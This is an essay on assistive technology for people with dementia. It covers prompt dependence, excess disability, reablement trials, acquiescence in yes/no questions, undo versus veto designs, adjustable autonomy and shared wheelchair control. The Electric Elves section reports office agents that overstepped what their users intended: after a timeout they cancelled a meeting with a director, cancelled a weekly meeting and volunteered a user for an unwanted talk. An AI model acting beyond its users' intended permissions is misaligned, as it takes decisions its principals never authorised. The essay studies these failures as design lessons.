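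Too much help could make a person less able in two ways. With prompt dependence, the person can still do a step but does it only when prompted. With excess disability, the person loses more function than their illness explains, because other people have taken away the person's practice, opportunities or belief that they can do it. In both cases, a person who needs to wash stands at the basin until somebody helps, but the remedies differ.

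### Waiting for the voice

When the man washes his hands alone, his wet hands and the sight of the soap prompt him to reach for it. If a voice always speaks two seconds after he wets his hands, telling him to use the soap, he still gets them clean. But the voice is easier to notice than the soap, and it always comes just before the action that gets his hands clean. After enough washes, he may respond to the voice instead of the soap. If the loudspeaker then fails, he won't reach for the soap, although he can still use it as well as before.

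Waiting can also be the sensible choice. If he needs eight seconds to remember the next step and the voice comes after five, waiting gets his hands clean sooner and with less effort. If the voice comes after twelve seconds, he does better by trying to remember it himself.

Teachers have several ways to help him respond to the natural cue, the sight of the soap bottle, instead of the prompt. They can fade the prompt over many washes, from a full instruction to the single word "soap" and then to a glance at the bottle. They can also use time delay, waiting before they prompt so that he sees the bottle first and can act on it. Helpers can also respond more warmly when he acts before the prompt than when he acts after it, which gives him more reason to try than to wait. A delay alone may achieve little if he is content to wait for the prompt, and praise may achieve nothing if he finds it insulting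 to be told he washed his hands nicely.

An adaptive prompter can end up increasing its prompts instead of fading them. If it records him using the soap after a prompt and hardly ever before one, it will raise its estimate of his need for prompts. It will then prompt him earlier, which leaves him even less chance to act first.

It is uncertain how easily people with dementia become dependent on prompts. They would have to learn to expect a prompt, and someone who retains little from one day to the next may learn this slowly or not at all. But people can pick up habits without remembering how, so someone with a poor memory could still become dependent.

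### Losing more than the illness takes

Excess disability, which Brody and colleagues studied among older people with mental impairments in the 1970s, can develop even if the person has learned nothing about prompts. It can begin when a carer dresses a woman because that is quicker. She then has no chance to show that she can do up a blouse. Staff who have never seen her do it record that she needs full help, so the next shift dresses her too. After a while she stops expecting to dress herself. After some months her shoulders are stiff, her fingers are out of practice, and she can no longer manage the buttons.

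These losses should reverse at different speeds. If she has only lacked the opportunity, she can dress herself as soon as somebody hands her the blouse and waits. If she has lost confidence, she may need days or weeks of encouragement. Lost strength may take months to return, or may never return. The speed at which an ability returns once the help stops is therefore a clue to why she lost it.

In *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants*, care staff in Hunan, China, describe residents who had grown used to relying on them after long periods of extensive help. One woman had always insisted on sitting in a wheelchair instead of lying in bed, but after a broken leg forced her to stay in bed, she refused the wheelchair. That change began with an injury rather than excessive help. The staff also have some reason to blame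 residents' inactivity on the residents' habits rather than their own.

An experiment can separate the effect of help from the effects of injury and illness. In a controlled trial published in 1982, Avorn and Langer found that nursing-home residents who got help with a puzzle later did worse at it than residents who got only encouragement. The trial shows that help can reduce later performance, but it doesn't show why. The helped residents may have lost confidence, or they may just have had less practice at doing the puzzle themselves. The puzzle was also a new task, so the result may not apply to familiar ones such as dressing, which people have done every day since childhood.

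### What staff respond to

In *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, Barton, Baltes and Orzech (1980) looked for a cause of dependence in the exchanges between residents and staff. Over 23 days, they recorded 563 actions by 36 residents and 865 by 17 staff members. Residents most often did things for themselves, while staff most often acted in ways that supported dependence. Even when a resident did something independently, the staff's response supported dependence more often than independence. For example, a woman who picked up her own comb would be more likely to have her hair combed for her than to be encouraged to continue.

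*On the social ecology of dependence and independence*, a replication, followed 40 residents for 14 days on each of three occasions, three months apart. The people around the residents consistently gave support when residents behaved dependently in washing or dressing, but did not respond in any particular way when residents looked after themselves.

Barton and colleagues infer that staff keep dependent behaviour going by rewarding it. The observed sequences fit that account, but they would also occur if staff helped people who needed help. Support counts as a reward only if it makes residents behave dependently more often, and observing the order of behaviour can't establish that. In the replication, residents' behaviour was very stable from one occasion to the next and looked much the same however long they had lived in the home. This counts against the stronger claim that staff train residents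 into dependence, because long-standing residents should then have been doing less for themselves. Perhaps residents become more dependent in the first few weeks after moving in, before most of these observations, or perhaps the staff's responses maintain dependence without increasing it.

The small number of staff is another limitation, since a few people's habits could account for much of the pattern. In *Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents*, Baltes, Burgess and Stewart observed 48 residents for an hour each morning over 11 days, but only six staff members cared for them, all on the same ward.

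An automatic prompter can easily have the same pattern built in. COACH spoke when someone stalled and did nothing when they carried on. Whether this rewards stalling depends on how the person feels about the voice. For the woman who told COACH to shut up, a prompt was more like a penalty for pausing. But a lonely man may stop more often if a voice says his name each time he does.

### Giving the task back

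If staff are taking over tasks that residents can do, residents should improve quickly when staff let them do those tasks again. Researchers tested this in five nursing homes in Pittsburgh, with 84 residents whose average age was 82. Their mean MMSE score was about 6 out of 30, well into the range for severe cognitive impairment.

Observers first recorded five mornings of usual care. For the next five days, the residents received "skill elicitation", an individual programme for finding out which parts of washing and dressing each person could still do and getting them to do those parts. Fifteen days of habit training then used the same methods to make the gains last.

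Within five days, residents spent a larger share of the session on dressing, both with and without assistance, and were less disruptive. Carers gave physical help for a smaller share of the time. The gains lasted through the three weeks of habit training. The researchers argue that five days is too short for people this impaired to relearn how to dress, so they must have had the ability all along. Strength doesn't return in five days either, so by the same reasoning these residents had lost mainly the opportunity to dress themselves.

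Two features of the study make the result less certain. Every resident went through the conditions in the same order, and no separate group stayed on usual care, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention. The researchers also measured dressing by how long residents spent on it, so a woman who struggles with one button for ten minutes scores better than a woman who has given up, although neither is dressed. The new care took considerably longer than usual care, which may be why staff had been doing so much for residents.

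Engelman, Altus and Mathews (1999), in *Increasing Engagement in Daily Activities by Older Adults with Dementia*, found a similar effect when nursing assistants prompted and praised residents. All five residents participated more in daily activities. The researchers compared the morning and afternoon shifts in a staggered design, which makes it less likely that some other event in the home explains the change.

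### Reablement at home

Reablement aims at the same recovery on a larger scale. Metzelthin, Thuesen and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Reablement as an Essential Support Approach for Dementia Care*, describe it as a way to enable people to take part in daily and social activities that matter to them. A typical programme lasts three or four months and includes six to twelve home visits. Staff agree goals with the person and the family, then try to help the person relearn tasks, for example by giving prompts and gradually withdrawing them. If that fails, they turn to aids such as signs, notes and calendars. Metzelthin and colleagues call the evidence promising, but they belong to a research network that promotes reablement.

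A large recent trial had more mixed results. In *Effectiveness of the Interdisciplinary Home-bAsed Reablement Programme (I-HARP) on improving functional independence*, Jeon, Simpson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people with dementia in Sydney, each with a family carer, to usual care alone or with the programme. I-HARP included up to six visits from an occupational therapist, up to four from a nurse, three support sessions for the carer, and up to A$1,000 of equipment or changes to the home. The main outcome was a score out of 100 for independence in everyday activities after four months. The table covers the 116 pairs who reached that point.

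| Dementia at the start | Usual care: start, 4 months, 12 months | I-HARP: start, 4 months, 12 months | Adjusted difference at 4 months (95% interval) | Adjusted difference at 12 months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 60.8, 51.1, 44.3 | 58.9, 52.7, 46.0 | 3.2 (−3.3 to 9.8) | 2.6 (−5.2 to 10.3) |
| Mild (66 people) | 73.3, 62.4, 50.0 | 66.3, 66.6, 56.7 | 9.0 (1.2 to 16.8) | 12.2 (1.9 to 22.4) |
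| Moderate or severe (50 people) | 43.0, 35.0, 36.3 | 49.7, 35.6, 32.8 | −4.4 (−15.6 to 6.8) | −7.2 (−18.8 to 4.5) |

Over the whole sample, I-HARP made no clear difference, and both groups declined. People with mild dementia did better with it, but Jeon and colleagues made that comparison only after the trial. Going by the published intervals, the gap between the two subgroups was about 13 points at four months and about 19 at twelve. The margin of error just includes zero at four months but excludes it at twelve. Severity may therefore matter, though Jeon and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to test this properly. The carers who supplied the scores also knew whether they had been through the programme, and a carer who has just had three sessions about independence may notice more of it.

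Jeon and colleagues report that people with mild dementia who had I-HARP declined 59 per cent less over a year than those who didn't, and compare this with the 36 and 40 per cent reported for the drugs lecanemab and donanemab. That comparison is much too favourable to I-HARP, because it sets a subgroup of 66 people, picked out afterwards, against drug trials with different patients and measures.

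Other trials have tested cognitive rehabilitation, a closely related approach that works on a few everyday goals chosen with the person. *The efficacy of cognitive stimulation, cognitive training, and cognitive rehabilitation* reports that functional ability was better by about half a standard deviation on average in four studies with 728 participants. The interval ran from almost zero to a full standard deviation, and the review rated the certainty of this result as low. Two other studies, with 484 participants, found no difference in activities of daily living. Most of the evidence on this approach comes from one large trial, and people may do no better at tasks outside the programme.

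None of these programmes isolates the effect of reducing help. I-HARP also removed hazards from people's homes, dealt with their medical problems and supported their carers. A benefit would therefore not prove that carers had been helping too much, and the lack of one doesn't prove that excessive help is harmless.

The severely impaired residents in Pittsburgh improved within a week, while people in Sydney with moderate or severe dementia showed no measurable gain in four months. These results may be compatible, because a person can regain only what other people have taken over, and nursing-home staff with many residents to dress may take over more than a husband at home does. I-HARP also depended on the person having goals and following plans, which Jeon and colleagues report, from separate interviews, was difficult for people with more severe dementia. In Pittsburgh, a helper stood beside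 the resident and prompted one movement at a time. If the results differed because of how much other people had taken over, the stage of someone's dementia is a poor guide to whether less help would benefit them, and a better one is how much others do for them that they could do themselves.

### When more help is the better choice

Dementia limits how far people can keep or increase their independence. In the Sydney trial, people in every group lost between 6 and 10 points of independence in about four months. Metzelthin and colleagues themselves accept this limit, and suggest that self-direction, participation and well-being may be better measures of success. Making a man struggle to shave himself could be unkind if he will lose the ability within months anyway.

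Letting people try also means letting them make mistakes, and a person who forgets his mistakes can't learn from them. If he reaches for the towel before the soap, the wrong movement may come more easily the next day, and he won't remember that it was wrong. Errorless learning is meant to avoid this. Like most-to-least prompting, it starts with enough help to prevent mistakes. But errorless methods also reduce help over time, so they don't justify giving full help indefinitely. In dementia, however, a carer may have to restore help months after withdrawing it.

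Some mistakes are dangerous as well as discouraging, and families often worry more about safety than about lost skills. The Sydney trial is a little reassuring. Over twelve months, 33 people fell in each group, but the I-HARP group had 93 falls and the usual-care group had 252. This suggests that encouraging people to do more for themselves need not make them fall more, at least if someone first removes hazards such as loose rugs.

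Help with one task can also leave a person with more energy for another. A woman who takes forty minutes to dress may be too tired for the choir she loves, and she might reasonably choose to let somebody else do the buttons. She would then appear worse off on a measure of independence in self-care.

For some people, being helped to dress is also company. If staff respond to residents who need help and ignore those who don't, a resident who becomes more independent may spend the morning alone. The COACH researchers counted fewer interactions with the carer as a benefit. That probably helps a busy carer, but the person washing at the basin may have liked having her there.

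### Measuring what a device does to ability

Astell (2006) warns in *Technology and personhood in dementia care* that doing things for people with dementia is a problem if it takes away their ability to do those things themselves, and applies this especially to smart technology. To find out whether a device has this effect, researchers have to measure what people can do without it after they have used it for a while.

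The COACH trial incidentally tested whether help had made people less able, because it removed the device halfway through. After two weeks of using it, the participants with moderate dementia did no worse without it than they had at the start. In tests of the CrossSense glasses, people still named more objects an hour after taking the glasses off than they had before putting them on. But two weeks and one hour are far too short to show the slow loss of a skill, and practice at the task could hide a small loss. Neither study shows what a prompter does to someone who uses it every day for a year.

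A device could collect much of the missing evidence itself. On one opportunity in ten, chosen at random, it could delay its prompt by an extra fifteen seconds and record whether the man acts. It should do this only where a delay is safe, so at the soap and not at the cooker. With five steps a day, that would give about 15 tests a month. If he does 60 per cent of the steps unaided, a month's figure will have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Even a comparison between the first and second halves of a year will have a margin of about 14 points, so the designer would have to combine results from many users to detect anything but a drastic change.

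These tests would show whether unaided performance is falling, but not whether the device is the cause, since dementia lowers it too. To separate the two effects, a designer could vary the speed of the prompts between steps. For half the users, picked at random, the device would prompt quickly for the soap and slowly for the towel, and for the other half it would do the opposite. Dementia affects both steps, so if unaided performance fell by 20 points over a year on the quickly prompted steps and by 10 on the others, the quick prompts would account for about half of the 20-point fall. COACH's model would need a figure like this before it could account for lost skill.

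If the man's performance does decline more on the quickly prompted steps, the designer still needs to know what kind of loss it is. Giving him more time, and then several weeks of practice with less help, would provide some evidence.

| Why he no longer does the step | When the prompt comes later | When he does more for himself over several weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt dependence | Waits at first, then may begin to act before it | Improves as the prompts fade |
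| Lack of opportunity | Acts almost at once | Keeps doing the step |
| Lack of practice | Tries, but slowly or clumsily | Improves gradually |
| The illness | Still needs the prompt, or doesn't respond to it | Improves little or not at all |

Real people will often fit more than one row, and a bad week can look like any of them. The device also can't detect a change in how the people around him behave. If his wife used to hand him the soap and wait, and now leaves it all to the device, he has lost practice that a record of prompts would not show.

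The designer would also have to ask which abilities the user wants to keep. If he has always hated shaving but loves making his own tea, the device can help with shaving as soon as he likes, but should wait longer before helping with the tea.

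## How should a system ask before it acts?

A designer can ask the man about shaving and tea in advance, when nothing is urgent and his wife can help him explain. During a task, the system has only a few seconds to check its guess. It can ask him a yes-or-no question, let him choose from a short list of guesses, announce what it is about to do and give him time to veto it, or ask a carer.

| Design | What the user must notice | What he must remember | What he must do | If nobody responds | If the guess is wrong |
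|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | The question | The question, until he answers | Say yes or no | Usually nothing happens | He says no, or says yes anyway and gets unwanted help |
| Short list | How the items differ | What he wanted in the first place | Pick one | Nothing happens | He has read the list for nothing, or settles for something close |
| Delay with a veto | The announcement | That he can stop it, and how | Object in time | The system acts | He stops it or puts up with it |
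| Question to a carer | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | The designer must choose a default | The carer says no, if she knows what he wants |

A question and a veto differ most when the user is silent. Suppose the system is 70 per cent sure that the man wants soap, and that he responds truthfully and in time half the time, whether or not he wants it. Over 100 occasions, a question that treats silence as a no leaves him without soap he wanted 35 times and never gives him soap he didn't want. A veto that treats silence as a yes always gives him soap when he wants it, but also gives him unwanted soap 15 times. The veto is therefore better unless unwanted soap is more than 35 / 15, or about 2.3, times as bad as missing soap.

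If a user never responds, a system that asks for permission never acts, and a system that offers a veto acts when the countdown ends. By choosing between the two, the designer has made the decision for the user, although the device still appears to consult them.

Asking a carer spares the user the effort of answering, but the carer may answer according to her own wishes. *Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability* reports the same concern about relatives and staff who answer research questions for someone else, because they may find it hard to set aside their own views.

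### Choosing from a list

Communication aids show how well a list of guesses can work. Many people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually takes away movement and speech, type by looking at letters on a screen, and a computer speaks the result. They usually type fewer than 10 words a minute, while English speakers can reach 190.

*Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) describes SpeakFaster, which lets the user type only the first letter of each word. For "I saw him play in the bedroom", the user types "ishpitb". A large language model, a program that predicts text, then finds phrases that fit those letters and are likely given the conversation so far. The researchers trained it on about 1.8 million examples, each containing a piece of conversation, an abbreviation and the full phrase.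 SpeakFaster shows the five most likely phrases, and when the user selects one, the computer says it aloud.

If the right phrase is missing, he can spell out part of a word, such as "bedr", and the model predicts again. If a phrase is wrong by one word, perhaps "backyard" instead of "bedroom", he can select that word and choose from alternatives with the same first letter. In the worst case he spells everything out, so a bad prediction slows him down but never prevents him from saying what he wants.

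Cai and colleagues first simulated a user who made no mistakes. SpeakFaster saved up to 66 per cent of keystrokes and an ordinary predictive keyboard saved 48 per cent, counting each click on a suggestion as a keystroke. SpeakFaster's saving is about 36 per cent larger, which is hard to reconcile with the 57 per cent in the paper's abstract. The initials alone were enough for about two-thirds of the phrases when the model had the earlier conversation, and for about half as many when it didn't.

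The researchers then tried SpeakFaster with 19 people who typed by hand on a phone. On average, they were 13 per cent faster than usual when they copied set dialogues and 10 per cent slower when they made up their own replies. The two men with ALS who tested it gained more. One went from 4.05 to 6.54 words a minute on set dialogues and from 4.37 to 6.38 when he wrote his own replies, though there were too few of his own replies to rule out chance. The other averaged 10.4 words a minute over 27 phrases in test conversations, compared with 8.1 in six months of everyday talk with relatives and carers, so part of his gain may reflect the different kind of conversation.

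Reading the suggestions takes time, which explains why the phone users gained so little. The harder it is for a person to act, the less accurate the suggestions need to be to justify that time. The first man needed about 13 seconds to choose a phrase in the set dialogues, and about 4 seconds for each keypress. If the right phrase would save him 20 keypresses, or 80 seconds, the list is worth reading when it has more than a 16 per cent (13/80) chance of containing that phrase. For someone who presses a key every half-second and reads the list in 4 seconds, the same phrase would save only 10 seconds, so the chance must be above 40 per cent.

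Both men had normal cognitive abilities, knew what they wanted to say and could tell the right phrase from one that was only close. A man with dementia who has forgotten why he is at the basin can't compare the items on a list with what he meant to do in the same way, and may pick whichever one looks sensible.

### Whose words are they?

Even a user who knows exactly what he wants to say may accept something slightly different because correcting it is slow. Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023), in *The less I type, the better*, warn that language models may fundamentally change how people use communication aids, from typing their own phrases to selecting a model's. According to *Let's look before we leap*, a paper from AssistiveWare, which makes such aids, the users in that study were concerned about the style and tone of the messages. Professionals worry more that a model will alter or invent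 what someone says. Users also worry that other people will unfairly doubt that their words are their own.

How much control people want seems to depend on the moment. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) cites research in which users accepted less control over their wording to make a joke before the conversation moved on. In *I, Robot?* (2025), the lead author, who uses a communication aid, helped build and test one that offers suggestions in a highly personalised style. The lead author had word-by-word control and could take part of a suggestion and leave the rest. The paper also recommends letting users specify what the model should build from, instead of having it continue their sentences freely. SpeakFaster partly does this by requiring every suggestion to match the letters the user typed. The findings in *I, Robot?* come from one person and an interface made for that person, but taking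 part of a suggestion could suit many people.

If a user accepts "I'm fine, thanks" because "I'm fed up, to be honest" would take another minute, a program that learns from his choices will offer him "I'm fine, thanks" more often. He also can't take back a phrase once the computer has spoken it aloud, and a ten-word correction at 6.5 words a minute takes about a minute and a half.

### When yes doesn't mean yes

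A person can say yes to a yes-or-no question without having understood it, whereas picking one of five phrases at least requires a choice. In 1981, Sigelman and colleagues drew attention to this problem, called acquiescence, in interviews with people with intellectual disability. *Questioning the answer* sums up acquiescence as "if in doubt, say yes" and notes that it has been widely accepted since the 1980s as a trait of the people themselves.

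Rubin (1995), in *Wording formats and biases in interview responses by adults with mental retardation*, varied the form of the question but not the topic. He asked 115 adults how they felt about good things, such as home and friends, and bad things, such as prison and pain. Only 15 per cent answered three pairs of yes-or-no questions without contradicting themselves. If everyone was equally likely to contradict themselves on each pair, they did so on nearly half of the pairs.

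The interviewer may cause some of these contradictions. Rapley and Antaki (1996), in *A conversation analysis of the acquiescence of people with learning disabilities*, studied interviews about quality of life and found that interviewers reworded questions and kept pressing for a plausible answer. Some people then changed their answers in ways that looked like acquiescence, while others resisted and kept their original answers. Kilsby, Bennert and Beyer (2002), in *Measuring and reducing acquiescence in vocational profiling procedures for first time job-seekers*, likewise point to the interviewer's dominance and to the wording and order of the questions. A prompter that asks "Do you want the soap?" and repeats the question ten seconds after a no applies the same kind of pressure.

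Acquiescence, whatever its cause, makes a yes weaker evidence than a no. Suppose a man says yes automatically 30 per cent of the time and otherwise answers truthfully. If he wants soap half the times the system asks, 77 per cent of his yeses are correct. If he wants it only one time in five, 45 per cent are. His noes are always correct in this example, but some people say no to everything instead. A designer can reduce the harm by wording the question so that an automatic yes leads to the milder result, such as "Shall I leave the light on?" instead of "Shall I turn the light off?"

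### Do people with dementia say yes to everything?

The evidence on dementia is less direct. In *Smartwatch-Based Interventions for People With Dementia*, memory clinic patients rated a device very favourably. Most answered consistently when the questionnaire reversed a statement, so they probably were not agreeing automatically, though they may have been polite. *How do quantitative studies involving people with dementia report experiences* cites research since the early 2000s indicating that people with dementia can answer standard questions about their own health and quality of life.

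Questions about the past are riskier. Deason, Tat and colleagues (2017), in *Response Bias and Response Monitoring*, note that people with Alzheimer's disease often say in recognition tests that they have seen items before when they haven't. This is a memory error rather than a wish to agree, but it could also lead someone to say "yes" wrongly when a dispenser asks, "Have you taken your tablet?"

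People may also understand a question but have reasons not to answer it frankly. In *A qualitative exploration of the content and face validity of preference-based measures*, one carer thought that people with dementia might hide problems because they feared being taken out of their homes. Someone who thinks a sensor system could get them moved into care has the same reason to tell it they are fine.

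Sometimes another person supplies the answer to a question the system asks the user. The Japan Times (2024) reports a study of 155 people in which researchers at Keio University and a Yokohama hospital identified possible Alzheimer's disease by whether patients turned to a carer for help when a doctor asked an easy question. If a man at home turns to his wife when the system asks him something, and she nods before he says yes, the system has received her answer rather than his.

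### Questions that work better

Asking "Do you want the soap or the towel?" instead of "Do you want the soap?" prevents an automatic yes, but the user may echo the question. Half of Rubin's participants tended to echo the wording of either-or and multiple-choice questions, though one either-or wording avoided this. A system could swap the order on another occasion and see whether the answer changes. If the user always picks the item named last, the answers don't show which item the user wants.

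Pictures seem to help more. In Rubin's study, a choice of five faces, from happy to sad, produced the most accurate answers and the highest response rate. *Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability* describes interviews with 29 adults that used 36 picture cards. Some people barely noticed the cards, while others relied on them heavily, going from picture to picture as they talked. A person may forget a spoken question while deciding how to answer it, according to *Outcome Measures in intellectual disability*. Pictures can help with this because they stay in view. At a washbasin, the soap and towel could serve the same purpose if a light showed which one the question was about.

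The system should ask about something present. In *Co-Designing and Evaluating a Multimodal Digital Application to Enable People With Dementia*, people with dementia complained that they couldn't tell what period "lately" meant, and many preferred questions about how they felt at that moment. *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* adds that questions requiring more mental effort are more likely to get biased answers. "Do you want the soap?" is therefore better than "Would you like some help with the next step?"

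A system can also look for a refusal in what the person does. If he pulls his hands away, turns off the tap or walks off, it should stop, even if he has just said yes. Someone who does nothing is much harder to read. *How adults with a profound intellectual disability engage others in interaction* (Antaki, Crompton and colleagues, 2016), a study of videos from a residential home, describes "blank recipiency", a way of approaching people that gave the other person almost nothing to respond to. If people in the same room struggle to interpret such a moment, a system with a camera over a basin is unlikely to do better.

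### Undoing instead of asking

Asking before acting interrupts the user every time, even when the system's guess is right. If the system instead acts and offers an undo, it bothers the user only when the guess is wrong, but the user has to notice the mistake and know how to reverse it.

Suppose a user always answers the system's questions correctly but loses 0.1 points each time he answers one. He loses 0.2 points when he undoes a wrong action and 1 point when he leaves it in place. If he undoes 90 per cent of wrong actions, he loses an average of 0.28 points for each one. The system should then act without asking if it is at least about 64 per cent sure, because the average loss from acting is below the 0.1 points he would lose by answering. If he undoes only 30 per cent, the average loss per wrong action rises to 0.76 points, and the system must be at least about 87 per cent sure.

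An undo option works well for frequent, minor actions with visible results, such as turning on a light for someone who can reach the switch. It is a poor safeguard when the user can't see that a setting has changed, because they won't know there is anything to reverse.

If a second dose of a tablet does 30 points of harm and cannot be undone, the system would have to be about 99.7 per cent sure before acting was better than asking and getting a correct answer. But asking protects a woman only if her answer is reliable. If she accepts and swallows every tablet she is offered, neither the question nor an undo option will prevent an overdose. A daughter who knows what her mother has taken could check, or the maker could build in a lock that releases at most one dose in any twelve hours, however sure the system is and whatever the woman says. The lock would not stop her from taking tablets from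 another packet.

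## How much control should the user keep, and who sets the level?

Every assistive system divides decisions between the machine and people. A dispenser with a twelve-hour lock, for example, takes one decision away from everybody and leaves the rest to people. A system's maker can fix this division permanently or let it change with the user, the task and the day.

Engineers often describe the division of control between person and machine with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. It runs from a person doing everything to a computer that acts alone and ignores the person. At level 5 the system acts only if the user approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the user vetoes the action within a limited time. But a single number can be misleading, because one machine may do several jobs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*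 (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and lets each have its own level. A powered wheelchair might look for obstacles by itself, suggest a route, and leave the steering to its user. A user who finds the chair too automatic may object to only one of the automated functions.

With adjustable autonomy, the division of control can change during use, either because the user changes a setting or because the system hands a decision to the user or takes it back.

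### The Electric Elves

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe Electric Elves, an office system with adjustable autonomy. Ten members of their research group at the University of Southern California used it heavily from June to December 2000. Each had a software agent called Friday that ran day and night. It tracked its user's location, told colleagues if he would be late for a meeting, ordered his lunch and could volunteer him to give a talk.

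At first, whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do. It also asked whether he wanted it to make such decisions by itself in future. It learned two sets of rules from his answers, one for choosing an action and another for deciding whether to consult him.

If the rules told Friday to consult its user and he didn't answer, it waited indefinitely while his colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided by itself. This led to some spectacular mistakes:

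- Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the director of his division.
- Pynadath's agent ran out of time waiting for him and cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- Another agent delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

Scerri and colleagues blame two of these mistakes, the meeting with the director and the unwanted presentation, on generalising too far from a few examples. The users had agreed that Friday could make "such decisions", but Friday grouped together decisions that the users considered different. Cancelling a chat with a colleague and cancelling a meeting with the director may look much the same in a record of a dozen facts. When a person lets a system act alone on one occasion, the system still has to guess which other occasions he would want that permission to cover.

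The time limit made things worse because it ignored where the user was. On average, users answered a message on their office computer in five minutes and a message on a handheld device in an hour. If the chance of an answer is the same in every minute, 63 per cent of office messages are answered within five minutes, but only 8 per cent of handheld messages. When the user was out, the five-minute limit therefore gave Friday the decision more than nine times in ten, even when it was likely to decide badly.

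### Buying time

The researchers replaced the learned rules with a model that plans a sequence of steps. Friday might ask the user, wait, and then decide by itself. It might also gain time, for example by postponing the meeting by fifteen minutes. The model compares sequences by how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon the user is likely to answer, and how much a delay would harm everyone else. The table shows the expected value of four plans in three situations.

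| Situation | Friday decides at once | Ask and wait for ever | Ask, then Friday decides | Ask, postpone, then Friday decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in his office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user out of the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user out of the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 14.6 | 7.7 |

For a small meeting, asking the user first is much better than deciding at once. For a large meeting where the user is away and has only a passive role, asking gains nothing because the user is unlikely to answer before the delay does too much harm. Postponing helps slightly in one case and makes things worse in the others.

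Waiting indefinitely looks so bad because the researchers assumed that the harm from a delay grows exponentially, as it might with a room full of impatient people. By their analysis, an agent should take a decision back once the expected harm from waiting longer outweighs the benefit of the user's better judgement. If the harm doesn't accelerate, and the user is as likely to answer in the next minute as in the last, an agent that was right to ask him should keep waiting. A man who has paused in front of the soap is close to this case because another minute does him no harm, but a pan on a hot ring is not, because the danger accelerates.

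Suppose a sensor detects such a pan two minutes before the food will burn. If the woman who put it there takes five minutes on average to answer a spoken question, she has a 33 per cent chance of answering in time. If the system first turns the heat down to a simmer, she has fifteen minutes, and the chance rises to 95 per cent. But if she takes two hours on average, turning the heat down raises the chance only from 2 to 12 per cent, so the system should use the extra time to phone somebody else. Scerri and colleagues likewise found that extra time helps most when the user is neither very likely nor very unlikely to answer soon.

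They also found that an agent doesn't always ask more often when mistakes are more harmful. As they raised the penalty for rescheduling a meeting, Friday asked its user more often at first and then less often. If the penalty is very small, a wrong guess does little harm, so Friday can go ahead. If it is very large, Friday can be confident that it should leave the meeting alone. The right choice is unclear enough to be worth a question only between these extremes.

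### What the users did with it

The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings over the seven months. For most users, about half of the meetings were late or cancelled, and the agents had usually made at least half of those changes on their own. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the earlier disasters. One reason is that its designers had set a large penalty for a wrongful cancellation and an infinite penalty for a fourth postponement. Its remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as asking a few minutes too early.

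This is encouraging, but the users included the people who built the system, and the researchers didn't compare the users' working lives with those of a group without agents. The system also had unintended effects. Users felt they had less privacy because a web page showed where they were. Some changed their behaviour, arriving a minute or two early for meetings in case their agent inferred that they were late and postponed the meeting.

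Users also wanted more say over when the agent could act. Few people could express their wishes as probabilities and costs, so the researchers let them state limits instead. Some users forbade Friday to move a meeting to lunchtime. A user who always made his own decisions in his office could forbid Friday to act there without asking. Friday then looked for the best plan within those limits. All the users together set only ten different limits, which suggests that a few simple rules covered most of what people minded about.

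The limits on LookOut, Horvitz's email assistant, were probability thresholds. A limit such as "never at lunchtime" is easier to understand, and the user can check whether the system has kept to it. It also works when the system's probability estimates are wrong.

### Two hands on one joystick

Friday and its user took turns to decide. In a powered wheelchair or robot arm with shared control, the person and the machine contribute to the same movement at the same time. The person pushes a joystick, the machine estimates where he wants to go, and a rule combines his command with the machine's:

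u = (1 − a) × u_user + a × u_robot

Here u is the command that the motors receive, u_user is the user's command, u_robot is the command the machine would give to reach the goal it has inferred, and a is the machine's share of control, between 0 and 1. At 0 the user has full control, and at 1 the machine does. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, call this policy blending and argue that a should depend on the machine's confidence in the inferred goal. The machine then has little influence when its confidence is low, and more as its confidence rises.

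Blending can fail even if both commands are sensible. Suppose a wheelchair is approaching a pillar and a is 0.25. Both the user and the machine try to go round it, the user by steering 10 degrees left and the machine by steering 30 degrees right. The user's share is 0.75 × 10, or 7.5 degrees left, and the machine's share is 0.25 × 30, or 7.5 degrees right. They cancel out, and the chair goes straight into the pillar.

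If the chair has to turn at least 8 degrees either way to miss the pillar, it will hit the pillar whenever a, the machine's share of control, is between 0.05 and 0.45. It would miss the pillar if the machine had no influence or most of the control. The collision happens because the chair blends two plans that pass the pillar on opposite sides.

Dragan and Srinivasa prove that a user can escape a standoff like this by changing his command, unless the machine always opposes him in exactly the proportion that cancels his command. If the man at the pillar steers 30 degrees to the left and the machine's command stays the same, the chair turns 15 degrees to the left and misses the pillar. But the proof doesn't guarantee that he will escape in time. Someone with slow reactions, or with a switch that gives only one strength of turn, may have no stronger command to give, and such people are the most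 likely to need the machine's help.

A designer can avoid the problem by checking the blended command before the motors carry it out. If the command would cause a collision, the chair can stop or follow only one of the two plans. The user's plan seems the better default if it is safe, since he has a reason for going left that the machine may not know.

### How confident, and about what?

The rule also depends on how the machine measures its confidence. In one simple measure from Dragan and Srinivasa's paper, confidence is zero beyond a chosen distance from the predicted object and rises steadily to 1 as the gripper reaches it. If the chosen distance is 50 centimetres and the gripper is 10 centimetres from a cup, confidence is 0.8. This number isn't a calibrated probability. For example, it will be very high for a cup that the gripper passes closely on its way to a bottle.

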